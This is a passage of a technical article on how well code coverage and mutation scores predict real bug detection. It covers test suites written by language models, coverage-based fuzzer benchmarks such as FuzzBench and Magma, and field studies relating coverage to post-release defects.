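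A suite detects the bug if at least one of its tests passes on the fixed version and fails on the buggy one. For suites written from fixed code, this imitates regression testing, where tests written for working code should fail if a later change breaks that code.

The researchers then computed correlations in three ways. For the pooled view, they drew 100 methods at random 1,000 times, each method with a suite from any of the models, and for each draw compared the average coverage of the 100 suites with the share of the 100 bugs those suites detected. The within-model view is the same calculation using only one model's suites. For the between-model view, they reduced each of the 13 settings to a single point, given by its overall coverage and overall share of bugs detected.

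For suites written from correct code, the within-model correlations between coverage and bug detection were typically below 0.2, and the pooled correlations were 0.37 to 0.39 for average coverage. Between models, the Pearson correlation reached 0.861 for average branch coverage and 0.863 for average raw mutation score. Kendall's tau was 0.76 for both measures, so the model setting with higher branch coverage in a pair also detected more of the real bugs about 88% of the time.

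The table gives the between-model correlations with bug detection. For the last three columns, Zhao and colleagues kept only 3, 5 or 10 randomly chosen tests from each suite.

| Measure | All tests | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
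| Raw mutation score | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Normalised mutation score | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

Holding the number of tests constant made little difference to branch coverage except in the smallest suites. The number of tests was a poor predictor of bug detection, with a correlation between models of only about 0.4, which was not statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a model writes as many tests as a method seems to need, whereas the earlier researchers chose their suite sizes themselves.

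The normalised mutation score, which counts only mutants in code that the suite runs, did worse than the raw score at every size. This suggests that the models differ more in how much of a method their tests run than in how well those tests check the code they run.

### How a score can rank models but not suites

The same data can have a correlation of 0.86 between models and one below 0.2 within each model. Suppose three models each write test suites for the same five buggy methods, with the following results.

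| Model | Coverage where the suite detects the bug (%) | Coverage where it misses the bug (%) | Average coverage | Bugs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50, 60, 80, 90 | 70% | 1 of 5 |
| B | 55, 95 | 65, 75, 85 | 75% | 2 of 5 |
| C | 60, 80, 100 | 70, 90 | 80% | 3 of 5 |

Within each model, the suites that detect the bug have the same average coverage as the suites that miss it, so the correlation between coverage and detection is zero. Across the three models, though, the correlation between average coverage and the number of bugs detected is 1. Pooling all 15 suites gives a correlation of 0.09.

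Coverage varies far more between methods than between models, and most of that variation is unrelated to whether the tests expose the bug. Averaging over many methods cancels it out, especially because all the models are tested on the same methods, and leaves the small but consistent differences between models. Average branch coverage over 318 methods can therefore help someone choose a model to write regression tests, but if two suites from that model have 70% and 90% coverage, a developer can infer very little about which is more likely to catch a bug.

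Each model wrote only one suite per method from each version, so comparisons within a model are between suites for different methods. They do not show whether a suite with more coverage of the same method would have detected more, the comparison Inozemtseva and Holmes made for whole programs.

Models tend to leave out certain kinds of input, which may help explain why their individual suites are so hard to judge by coverage. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models wrote for complex Java functions. Where a null (a missing value) was a relevant input, the tests tried one only 34.8% of the time. They tried negative numbers 23.8% of the time and empty inputs 38.8%, compared with more than 93% for the two values of a true-or-false input. Leaving out such inputs often has no effect on coverage, as with the shop's order of exactly 100.

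### How much weight 13 points can bear

The between-model result rests on 13 points that are not fully independent, because two models appear twice and several others come from the same developer. Even if the points were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.96 for branch coverage, which has a correlation of 0.861, and from 0.10 to 0.87 for statement coverage, which has a correlation of 0.617. The intervals overlap so much that the apparent advantage of branch coverage could be due to chance.

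Zhao and colleagues also looked at many coefficients, including 80 in their between-model tables that relate coverage or mutation score to real bugs. If there were no relationship, about four of these 80 would still be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test. The Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment that divides the threshold by the number of tests, requires a *p*-value below about 0.0006. The main results for branch coverage (*p* = 0.00016) and raw mutation score (*p* = 0.00014) meet this threshold, but those for statement coverage (*p* = 0.025) and modified condition coverage (*p* = 0.041) do not.

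The correlation also depends on how coverage is averaged. The figures above come from computing coverage for each method and then taking the mean. Dividing the total number of covered branches by the total number of branches across all methods instead lowers the correlation for branch coverage from 0.86 to 0.54, and from 0.86 to 0.18 with five tests per suite. This gives a method with 100 branches fifty times the weight of a method with two, while each bug still counts once, so there is good reason to prefer the mean. But benchmarks do not all average in the same way, and a published coverage score may be the less informative kind.

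The bugs in Defects4J are also public, so the models may have seen the developers' own tests during training. Zhao and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they point out that the same model wrote very different tests for the buggy and fixed versions of a method, which suggests that it was responding to the code it was given rather than reproducing memorized tests.

The study covers only Java, and all its models date from 2025 or earlier. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 self-contained Python classes. Each configuration was combined with four different prompts, and median line coverage was 100% in all 40 combinations, so it could not be used to rank the configurations. Average mutation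 scores were also close, between about 90% and 95%. The configurations differed much more in the share of their suites that ran to completion, which ranged from 16.5% for DeepSeek Reasoner to 77.8% for GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning.

This limits where the between-model correlation is useful, but it does not refute the correlation, since Al-Ahmad and colleagues did not measure real bugs. Harder tasks leave more room for models' scores to differ. In the benchmark by Le Quang and colleagues, where the tests have to work inside a real project, the best model's line coverage was only 12% in Rust and 44% in Go.

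### When the model reads the buggy version

The results above are for tests written from correct code. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models buggy code, coverage correlated only weakly with detecting the bug in all three views, including between models. They could not repeat the analysis for mutation score because mutation testing requires tests that pass on the original program, which here was the buggy one. They would have had to discard any test that exposed the bug.

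One of their examples is StringUtils.equals, a Commons Lang library method that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. Java has several types of object that hold text, including String and StringBuilder, and the method should return true whenever the characters match. The buggy version uses String's built-in comparison, which returns true only if the other object is also a String, so it returns false when comparing "abc" in a String with "abc" in a StringBuilder.

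Given the fixed version, the model wrote a test asserting that the two objects are equal. Given the buggy version and an otherwise identical prompt, it asserted that the same two objects are not equal. This second test reaches the fault, triggers it and checks the incorrect result it produces, but passes because the model copied the bug into the expected answer. The test will fail if a developer later fixes the method.

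The example also suggests why branch coverage works better on correct code. The fixed version of the method has an extra branch for text that is not all in Strings, so a suite must try such a case to cover every branch, and a test that does so is likely to expose the bug. The buggy version lacks that branch, so a few tests that use only Strings can cover all of it. Many bugs are missing cases like this one, and coverage only measures how much of the existing code the tests run.

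Zhao and colleagues do not report the coefficients for buggy code. They describe them only as weak, which on their scale means below 0.4. With 13 data points, a correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the between-model result is not conclusive on its own.

A companion paper by the same researchers, *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), makes this more convincing. Using the same methods and model settings, they counted the tests that exposed each bug and the tests that treated the buggy behavior as correct, passing on the buggy version and failing on the fixed one.

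| Average share of a model's tests | Written from buggy code | Written from fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Expose the bug | 2.98% | 8.51% |
| Assert the bug | 3.84% | 0.46% |

When the models read buggy code, their tests were more likely to assert the bug than to expose it. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from correct code also wrote the most bug-asserting tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. This is partly because some models write more tests, but the correlation is still 0.72 when comparing shares instead of counts. A model that follows the code closely will write tests that match the code's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

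Models rank differently when they write tests from buggy code than when they write them from correct code. OpenAI's o4-mini had the third-highest share of bug-exposing tests when it worked from correct code (9.5%) and the lowest when it worked from buggy code (1.4%). Qwen3-Coder-Plus was near the bottom on correct code and at the top on buggy code. Across the 13 settings, the correlation between the two shares is about −0.2, so a model's rank on correct code doesn't predict how well it finds bugs that are already there. Zhao and colleagues recommend testing that ability directly, by giving models buggy code and counting the bugs their tests expose.

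In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar pattern with 11 earlier models. They gave each model task descriptions from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, along with either correct or incorrect code. When the code was incorrect rather than correct, the share of bugs detected fell from 87.4% to 75.0%, and the share of tests with the right expected answer fell from 80.4% to 57.1%. Coverage fell less, from 98.4% to 91.7%, which would still look excellent on a benchmark. On 41 examples from real projects, bug detection fell from 13.5% to 7.1%.

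Huang and colleagues also counted all the tests that passed on incorrect code, as a measure of how much that code had misled the models. This count is much too high, because most inputs do not trigger the bug. In the companion paper, about 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy version of a method also passed on the fixed version.

### Tests that run the fault and approve it

Automated test generators can make the problem worse by how they filter tests. Many keep a new test only if it passes on the current code, and often only if it also adds coverage. If the code has a bug, this filter discards tests that expose the bug and keeps tests that assert the buggy behavior. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied this in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, using 145 past changes to three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They planted faults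 that each project's own tests missed and asked a model to write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests asserted the faulty behavior and 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. They could count the second group only by suspending the usual filter. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that asserted faulty behavior still passed only on the faulty code.

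These faults were mutants, chosen because the existing tests missed them, so the exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary bugs. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) used mistakes made by language models. They collected 6,066 faulty Python programs from five models, generated a pool of tests for each program, and picked suites that matched the whole pool's statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. On average, the suites triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults, meaning that the program gave a wrong output during the test. They detected only 1% to 2%, mainly because the tests' expected answers were wrong. Picking suites by coverage or by mutation score made little difference. The study kept only hard faults, at most one per task and model, which lowers both figures but does not explain the gap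 between them.

The information a model reads before it writes a test seems to matter more than how much code the test covers. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026), tests guided by code coverage detected 18.2% of the faults in HumanEval programs, while tests guided by how much of the written prompt they covered detected 48.9%. The tests guided by code coverage triggered about three times as many faults as they detected. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model's tests detected 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing tests detected 5. That comparison greatly favoured the model, which had seen a description of each bug and the code that fixed it.

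Without such help, a model can write better tests when it doesn't see the code. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models the buggy method, the tests detected the bug in an average of 45 of the 318 methods. When they removed the body of the method and left only its name, inputs and surrounding code, the number rose to 55. It rose to 73 when the model first described what the method was meant to do and then wrote the tests from that description alone. Giving the model both the description and the buggy code lowered the number to 52.

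## Rankings of fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs to make it fail. Researchers compare fuzzers much as AI leaderboards compare models. They run several on a fixed set of programs and rank them by a score, usually code coverage, although people use fuzzers to find bugs. Researchers can also count the bugs each fuzzer finds, so they can check the coverage ranking against one that is much closer to the target quality.

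FuzzBench, a free service that Google launched in 2020, is a widely used leaderboard of this kind. Its default experiment runs each fuzzer 20 times for 23 hours on each of more than 20 open-source programs (Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues, *FuzzBench*, 2021). FuzzBench ranks the fuzzers on each program by coverage, averages the ranks, and shows the result in a diagram borrowed from machine learning, where researchers use it to compare algorithms over many datasets. OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests hundreds of open-source projects, replaced the fuzzer AFL with its successor AFL++ because of the latter's results on FuzzBench.

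Metzman and colleagues give two reasons for ranking fuzzers mainly by coverage. First, a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs, and most fuzzers rely on separate tools to detect failures, so their main job is to produce inputs that reach new code. Second, bugs are rare. A program may have tens of thousands of branches but only a handful of known bugs, so a few lucky finds can decide which fuzzer ranks first.

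### Strong correlation, moderate agreement

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested whether the fuzzer with the most coverage also finds the most bugs. They ran 10 fuzzers on 24 C programs, 20 times each for 23 hours, which took about 13 years of processor time. They chose program versions known to contain relatively many bugs, but counted any bug the fuzzers found, not just those on a list made in advance. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, most of them duplicates. Automatic grouping reduced these to 409, and two engineers then reduced those to 235 distinct bugs. No fuzzer found a bug in seven of the 24 programs.

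In the other 17 programs, coverage and the number of bugs found rose together as the fuzzer ran, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.91. A high correlation is easy to get here because neither total can fall during a run, and the total electricity used would also correlate very strongly with the number of bugs found.

A leaderboard ranks fuzzers by their results after the same amount of time, so Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by average branch coverage and, separately, by average number of bugs found. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.38 after an hour and 0.49 after 23 hours.

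An invented example shows how the two results can both be true. Four fuzzers run on one program, and each cell gives the branches covered and the bugs found so far.

| Fuzzer | After 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 23 hours | Final rank by coverage | Final rank by bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 / 1 | 5,600 / 2 | 6,000 / 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4,800 / 2 | 5,300 / 3 | 5,700 / 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4,500 / 1 | 4,900 / 3 | 5,200 / 4 | 3 | 2 |
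| D | 4,000 / 0 | 4,300 / 1 | 4,500 / 2 | 4 | 4 |

Along each row, more coverage always comes with more bugs, so the correlation over time is 1 for every fuzzer. To compare the two final rankings, take the difference *d* between each fuzzer's ranks. With *n* fuzzers and no ties, Spearman's coefficient is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here the differences in rank are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so Σ*d*² is 6 and *ρ* is 0.4. The fuzzer with the most coverage ranks third for bugs found. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse pattern in tests written by language models, where coverage correlated strongly with bug detection between models but hardly at all within one model.

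Some differences between fuzzers may be due to chance, so Böhme and colleagues also compared fuzzers two at a time, using only programs where the pair differed significantly in both coverage and bugs found. At the usual significance levels, the fuzzer with higher coverage found fewer bugs on 10% to 15% of those programs. These conflicts fell to 4% when both differences had to be significant at *p* ≤ 0.0001. But a developer whose fuzzers have found no bugs can only test the difference in coverage. With the strict threshold applied to coverage alone, the two measures conflicted on 18% of programs. Even a highly significant lead in coverage therefore doesn't reliably show which fuzzer finds more bugs in a particular program.

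One reason is that reaching faulty code is only the first step in exposing a fault, as the tests of the shop's discount function showed. The developers of Magma, another fuzzing benchmark, put real, previously fixed bugs back into current versions of programs. They added a check to each bug that records when a fuzzer reaches the faulty code and when it triggers the fault. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three fuzzers on the latest version for 24 hours. Together, the fuzzers reached 77 of the 127 bugs but triggered only 43, so 44% of the bugs they reached stayed hidden. In a more extreme case, automated tools had run a faulty line in the video library FFmpeg five million times without exposing a 16-year-old bug, according to Anthropic (reported by PiunikaWeb, 2026).

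### Is the bug count itself reliable?

Böhme and colleagues treated the bug ranking as the standard for judging the coverage ranking. But if the bug ranking depends heavily on which programs are in the benchmark, even an excellent proxy will often disagree with it. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, 2026) examined this possibility using split-half reliability, a method psychologists use to check questionnaires.

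The method divides the benchmark's programs at random into two equal halves, *B*₁ and *B*₂. Let *R*(*m*, *B*) be the ranking of the fuzzers by measure *m* on the programs in *B*. The split-half reliability of *m* is the average correlation between its rankings on the two halves, taken over many ways of splitting the benchmark:

*γ*(*m*) = average of *ρ*(*R*(*m*, *B*₁), *R*(*m*, *B*₂)).

Madadi and colleagues also define a proxy version, which ranks the fuzzers by coverage on one half and by bugs on the other:

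*ω* = average of *ρ*(*R*(coverage, *B*₁), *R*(bugs, *B*₂)).

If *ω* is higher than *γ*(bugs), then fuzzers' coverage on the old programs predicts how they will rank by bugs on new programs better than their bug counts on the old programs do. A single invented split shows how a proxy can predict the target better than the target predicts itself.

| Fuzzer | Coverage rank, half 1 | Coverage rank, half 2 | Bug rank, half 1 | Bug rank, half 2 |
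|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The coverage rankings from the two halves have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, while the two bug rankings have a correlation of zero. Yet the coverage ranking from either half has a correlation of 0.8 with the bug ranking from the other half. The two bug rankings differ from the order A, B, C, D in different ways, while both coverage rankings are close to that order.

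For FuzzBench, Madadi and colleagues reused Böhme and colleagues' data, keeping nine fuzzers and the 16 test targets where enough of those fuzzers had found bugs. For Magma, they ran eight fuzzers on 18 test targets, again 20 times for 23 hours each. They then averaged over as many as 10,000 splits of each benchmark.

| Ranking on one half → ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
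| Coverage → coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs → bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage → bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Coverage rankings were highly repeatable on both benchmarks. Bug rankings were moderately repeatable on Magma and weakly repeatable on FuzzBench, where a fuzzer that ranked first on one half of the benchmark often ranked fourth to sixth on the other. Coverage rankings predicted a new bug ranking much better than bug rankings did on FuzzBench, and about equally well on Magma.

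Magma's bug rankings are probably steadier because its developers added bugs to every program. FuzzBench relies on bugs its programs already contained, and these are unevenly spread. One of the 16 targets had 49 known bugs, while several had only one. On a target with a single bug, the ranking depends entirely on how often each fuzzer finds that bug. When Madadi and colleagues compared bug rankings from one FuzzBench target with those from another, the average correlation was 0.07, which is close to random. For coverage rankings, the average was 0.31, and it passed 0.7 when they compared two sets of five targets.

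These figures describe half a benchmark, and a full one is more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of a test *k* times as long as

*kγ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*γ*).

With *k* = 2, the bug ranking from all 16 FuzzBench targets would have a reliability of about 0.54, and the coverage ranking about 0.91. A bug ranking would need roughly 72 targets to be as repeatable as a coverage ranking from eight, or about nine times as many.

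Böhme and colleagues found that running each fuzzer more than 20 times on each program hardly improved the agreement between coverage and bugs. The main source of noise is that each program contains so few bugs, and another program of the same kind would contain different ones. Even the number of bugs and the time taken to find the first bug, two direct measures from the same runs, produced rankings with a correlation of only 0.67, so the 0.49 for coverage is much weaker evidence against coverage than it first appears.

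### How much the coverage result proves

Coverage can win this contest without being a very close match for bug finding. Suppose researchers could rank fuzzers by coverage and by bugs on an unlimited supply of similar programs, and let *r* be the correlation between those two noise-free rankings. By a standard approximation for noisy measures,

*ω* ≈ *r* × √(*γ*(coverage) × *γ*(bugs)).

Coverage then predicts a new bug ranking better than bugs do whenever *r* is greater than √(*γ*(bugs) / *γ*(coverage)). This threshold is 0.67 for FuzzBench and 0.88 for Magma. Coverage therefore wins clearly on FuzzBench partly because the bug counts are so noisy. Solving the approximation for *r* gives an encouraging value of about 0.9 on Magma, but an impossible 1.1 on FuzzBench. Estimates from eight or nine fuzzers, several of them variants of AFL, are too rough to show how closely the underlying rankings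 match.

High split-half reliability also doesn't prove that a measure is valid. Ranking fuzzers alphabetically would give the same order on every half of every benchmark, for a reliability of 1, but we would learn nothing from it about bugs. Coverage's split-half reliability of around 0.8 only shows that its ranking is stable. The evidence that coverage is informative is its correlation of about 0.6 with bugs on other programs.

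The bug counts also have gaps that more data of the same kind would not fill. In a 2026 keynote, *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?*, Kevin Borgolte of Ruhr University Bochum suggested that the results from Madadi and colleagues might instead mean that the bug-based benchmarks are just not good. FuzzBench counts only bugs that at least one competing fuzzer found, and nearly all of these fuzzers search by keeping inputs that reach new code. Bugs that this kind of search tends to miss are therefore unlikely to affect either ranking.

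Borgolte gives the example of a loop that copies input into a space for ten characters. An input of five characters and one of fifty run the same code, but only the longer one overflows the space. A fuzzer that has already tried the short input may discard the long one because it adds no coverage. StorFuzz, a fuzzer from Borgolte's group that also tracks the data a program stores, found 50 new bugs in seven projects that OSS-Fuzz already tested, including one that had been in the video player VLC since 2011. Comparisons of mostly coverage-guided fuzzers give little evidence of how those fuzzers would rank against a tool like StorFuzz.

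Magma avoids part of the problem by fixing its list of bugs in advance, but Böhme and colleagues point out that such a list may overrate fuzzers that helped discover the listed bugs and underrate fuzzers that are good at finding unknown ones. Putting many old bugs into one version of a program can also make one bug hide another. Böhme and colleagues recommend reporting both coverage and bugs found, on at least ten representative programs.

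Split-half reliability also doesn't show whether a ranking would hold on a different kind of benchmark, since both halves come from the same one. Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022), in *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, compared four fuzzers on 11 programs and found that coverage rankings changed with the size of the programs and with the sample inputs the fuzzers started from. On one program, AFL++ came first and LibFuzzer last when the starting inputs came from earlier LibFuzzer runs. With starting inputs from AFL, LibFuzzer rose to second and AFL++ fell to third. A developer choosing a fuzzer should therefore look for results on programs and starting inputs similar to their own.

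### Errors in the coverage figures

These comparisons all depend on correct coverage figures. Holl, Weiß and Borgolte (2026), in *The Things That Count*, checked how FuzzBench produces these figures and found problems at every stage. In one case, the coverage tool reported that a branch in the SQLite database had run about 18 quintillion times. To save work, the tool calculates some counts by subtracting one counter from another. Several threads had updated the same counters at once and missed an increment, so the subtraction gave −1, which the computer read as a large positive number. An error like this can mark a branch as covered when no input has run it.

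Other errors arise because FuzzBench measures coverage after the fuzzing run, by replaying the inputs each fuzzer saved. The test setup for HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display, simulates running out of memory at pseudo-random moments. The sequence of these moments carries over from one input to the next. FuzzBench replays the inputs in order of size instead of their original order, so the failures occur in different places and the inputs can cover different branches. When Holl and colleagues restarted the program before each input, the same saved inputs often gave very different coverage totals. In firmware, a triggered bug can itself inflate coverage, according to *FirmReBugger* (2026).

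Some of the problems concern what should count as a branch. C++ programmers often write a function once as a template, from which the compiler makes several versions for different types of data. FuzzBench merges these versions when it counts branches. Holl and colleagues counted them separately, which raised HarfBuzz's total from 17,228 branches to 32,658 and changed the leader:

| Fuzzer | Median branches covered, versions merged | Median branches covered, versions separate |
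|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 10,920 | 21,044 |
| LibAFL | 11,073 | 21,042.5 |
| libFuzzer | 10,616 | 20,101.5 |
| honggfuzz | 9,192.5 | 17,652 |

A bug may exist in only one version of a function, so the separate count is arguably better. Split-half reliability may not reveal this kind of problem, because a counting rule that consistently favors one fuzzer will favor it on both halves of the benchmark.

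The evidence so far does not suggest that these errors overturn the main findings about coverage. The results are preliminary and cover only four fuzzers and three of FuzzBench's 23 programs. On Bloaty, another large C++ program, AFL++ led under both ways of counting. Even on HarfBuzz, the new count turned LibAFL's lead of 153 branches into a near tie, with AFL++ ahead by only 1.5 branches over ten runs. Significance tests are meant to keep researchers from drawing conclusions from a gap that small, but *SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences, found that researchers often disregarded the guidelines on using them.

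## Coverage and defects in released software

Laboratory studies measure how well test suites detect faults that researchers planted or picked. After a release, the faults that matter are the ones the tests missed and users ran into. Several studies have compared coverage with the bugs people later reported or fixed. Most found a weak correlation or none, but in some of the same data, well-covered code has only about half as many bugs as poorly covered code.

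### A hundred Java projects

In *Code coverage and postrelease defects* (2017), Kochhar, Lo and colleagues studied 100 open-source Java projects of 5,000 to 238,000 lines. For each project, they chose a stable release at least six months old, ran its tests, and counted the resolved bugs reported against it. Coverage ranged from 0.1% to 93% and averaged 38%. The Spearman correlation between a project's coverage and its number of bugs was −0.06, which was not statistically significant. With 100 projects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.14, so the result rules out a strong correlation but not a modest one.

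Larger projects had more bugs and lower coverage, which should have made coverage look more useful than it was. When Kochhar and colleagues counted bugs per line of code instead, the correlation with coverage became 0.16, so projects with higher coverage had slightly more bugs per line, though again not significantly. They found a significant correlation of −0.36 between the number of bugs and coverage divided by complexity (the number of independent paths through the code). But that ratio is low mainly in large projects, which have more bugs anyway, and the correlation disappeared when they counted bugs per line.

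They also traced bugs to individual files, using the code changes that fixed them. Across 33,798 files, the correlation between coverage and bugs was only −0.02, and they concluded that coverage has no impact at the file level. Their totals suggest otherwise when bug counts are divided by line counts, as in the last column below.

| Coverage of the file | Files | Lines of code | Bugs | Bugs per 100,000 lines |
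|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 20,212 | 2,186,998 | 588 | 26.9 |
| 30% to 60% | 2,734 | 384,073 | 84 | 21.9 |
| 60% to 80% | 3,644 | 502,981 | 78 | 15.5 |
| 80% or more | 7,208 | 633,969 | 91 | 14.4 |

The best-covered files had 47% fewer bugs per line than the worst-covered ones. The correlation is still close to zero because at least 97.5% of the files had no recorded bug. Even if every file with a bug had lower coverage than every file without one, the Spearman correlation would be only about −0.27. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of ceiling in laboratory data.

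Kochhar and colleagues also fitted a regression that controlled for a file's complexity, how often developers had changed it, and how many other classes it used. Each additional percentage point of branch coverage was associated with 0.3% fewer bugs. They call this effect very small, but the model predicts about 26% fewer bugs (1 − *e*^(−0.3)) in a file with 100% branch coverage than in one with none. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 40%. The file-level data are also incomplete. They include 841 bugs, compared with about 2,270 in the project-level data, partly because developers did not always say which bug a fix was for.

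### Files with full coverage or none

Gren and Antinyan (2019), in *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality*, studied unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, in a telecommunications product with more than two million lines of code. They kept only files with coverage of exactly 0% or 100% throughout a release cycle of about a year, because a half-covered file of 1,000 lines has far more untested code than a half-covered file of 100 lines. That left 680 files. Defects included anything that integration tests, system tests or customers with trial releases found after unit testing, so some may never have reached the final release.

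The number of defects had a correlation of −0.17 with statement coverage and −0.19 with branch coverage. Squaring these gives 2.9% and 3.6%, which Gren and Antinyan interpret as the share of the variation in defects that coverage explains. They argue that companies should expect much more from an activity that, together with coding, can take up to 40% of their resources. In *Mythical Unit Test Coverage*, Antinyan and Staron (2019) studied a large Ericsson product and likewise found that coverage measures were no "tangible help" in producing defect-free software. The two papers share an author and an industry, so they may not be independent evidence.

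Even when coverage explains only 3% of the variation in defects, covered files can be much less likely to contain one. Suppose 27 of 340 fully covered files contain a defect, compared with 68 of 340 files with no coverage. The covered group has 60% fewer defective files, but the correlation is −0.17 and coverage explains only 3% of the variation. Most files in both groups have no defect, and coverage is a poor guide to exactly which files do. A manager deciding whether unit tests are worth their cost needs to know how many defects they prevent, which the 3% figure does not measure.

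### Later fixes to covered code

Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues (2016), in *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?*, asked whether well-tested code needs fewer fixes later. They measured the coverage and mutation scores of 49 open-source Java projects as they stood on 1 December 2014. They then counted later bug fixes to each statement, block, method and class. They stopped counting when someone changed the code for another reason, because the old tests might no longer apply.

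| Unit | Kendall correlation between coverage and fixes | Average fixes if covered | Average fixes if not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | −0.13 | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Block | −0.21 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Method | −0.13 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Class | −0.04 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The averages account for code size. Covered statements, blocks and methods needed roughly half as many fixes as those that no test ran, even though the correlations are weak. The difference for classes was not significant, but that comparison means less because a class counts as covered if a test runs just one of its statements. However, classes with 100% coverage needed nearly four times as many fixes as the rest, a result that Ahmed and colleagues call strange and do not explain.

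Mutation scores also separated poorly tested code from the rest. Among methods that tests ran, those with a mutation score of at least 25% averaged 0.32 fixes, and those below 25% averaged 0.90. At a threshold of 75%, the averages were 0.34 and 0.53, and at 100% the difference was not significant. Ahmed and colleagues therefore advise developers to test uncovered code first and then code with low mutation scores. They also warn researchers not to treat a lead of a few percentage points as proof that one testing technique is better.

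Ahmed and colleagues used an automatic classifier to identify bug fixes among code changes. In their check, it found only 43% of the real fixes, and 37% of the changes it labelled as fixes were something else. If these errors were unrelated to coverage, they would have made the difference between covered and uncovered code look smaller than it was.

*Impact of Coverage on Bug Density* (2017) found similar evidence in SAP HANA, a large commercial database system that SAP had developed for more than ten years. In 70 of 72 time periods, the covered code had fewer bugs than expected if bugs were spread evenly across the program.

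### Why the links are weak

Developers may test risky code more because they expect it to fail. In the following invented example, tests halve the number of bugs in both risky and simple code.

| | Tested files | Bugs in tested files | Untested files | Bugs in untested files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky code | 800 | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| Simple code | 200 | 2 | 800 | 16 |
| All code | 1,000 | 42 | 1,000 | 36 |

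A researcher who saw only the bottom row would find more bugs in the tested files and might conclude that tests are useless or harmful. Differences in project size can also make tests look this way. *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* (2026) describes a survey of more than 20,000 open-source projects in which projects with more tests had slightly more defects, but also tended to have more code and more developers. A later study of Java projects found that the weak positive link between tests and defects persisted through 2021.

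Something similar may have happened in *Test Coverage and Post-Verification Defects* (2009), an influential industrial study in which Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong examined Windows Vista and a call-centre reporting system from Avaya. According to Kochhar and colleagues, higher coverage went with slightly fewer defects at Avaya but more defects at Microsoft. When Mockus and colleagues allowed for differences in the code and its history, higher coverage went with fewer defects, though the effect was small. They found no sign that the benefit tapers off at high coverage. But as Gren and Antinyan point out, Mockus and colleagues also found that the effort needed rises exponentially with coverage, so the last few percentage points may still not be worth the effort.

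Usage also affects how many bugs are reported, because people can report only the bugs they run into. Heavily used code will have more reported bugs than equally faulty code that hardly anyone runs, and developers have good reason to test heavily used code more. Uneven usage can also make high coverage misleading. Chang's *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, a Microsoft Research article about Nagappan's work, gives the example of a program with 99% coverage whose customers mostly use the untested 1%. Microsoft developers were not surprised when Nagappan's group told them that coverage was not the best predictor of failures after release.

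Many of the bugs that reach users also have causes that covering more lines would not address. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa et al., 2026) compared 7,128 bugs that surfaced after release with the same number that developers caught earlier in the same C, C++ and Java projects. The later bugs were concentrated in older code that developers had changed often, and the two groups differed more in the code's history than in its structure. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that many such bugs appear only under heavy load, in rare situations or with particular combinations of settings.

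The way a company organises its work can predict software failures better than measurements of the code. Chang reports that Nagappan's group predicted which parts of Windows were prone to failure from facts such as how many groups had contributed to a component and how its engineers fitted into the reporting structure. Their predictions had 85% precision (the share of flagged components that were failure-prone) and 85% recall (the share of failure-prone components that were flagged). Predictions based on coverage, complexity and the amount of recent change all did worse.

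### What field data can show about cause

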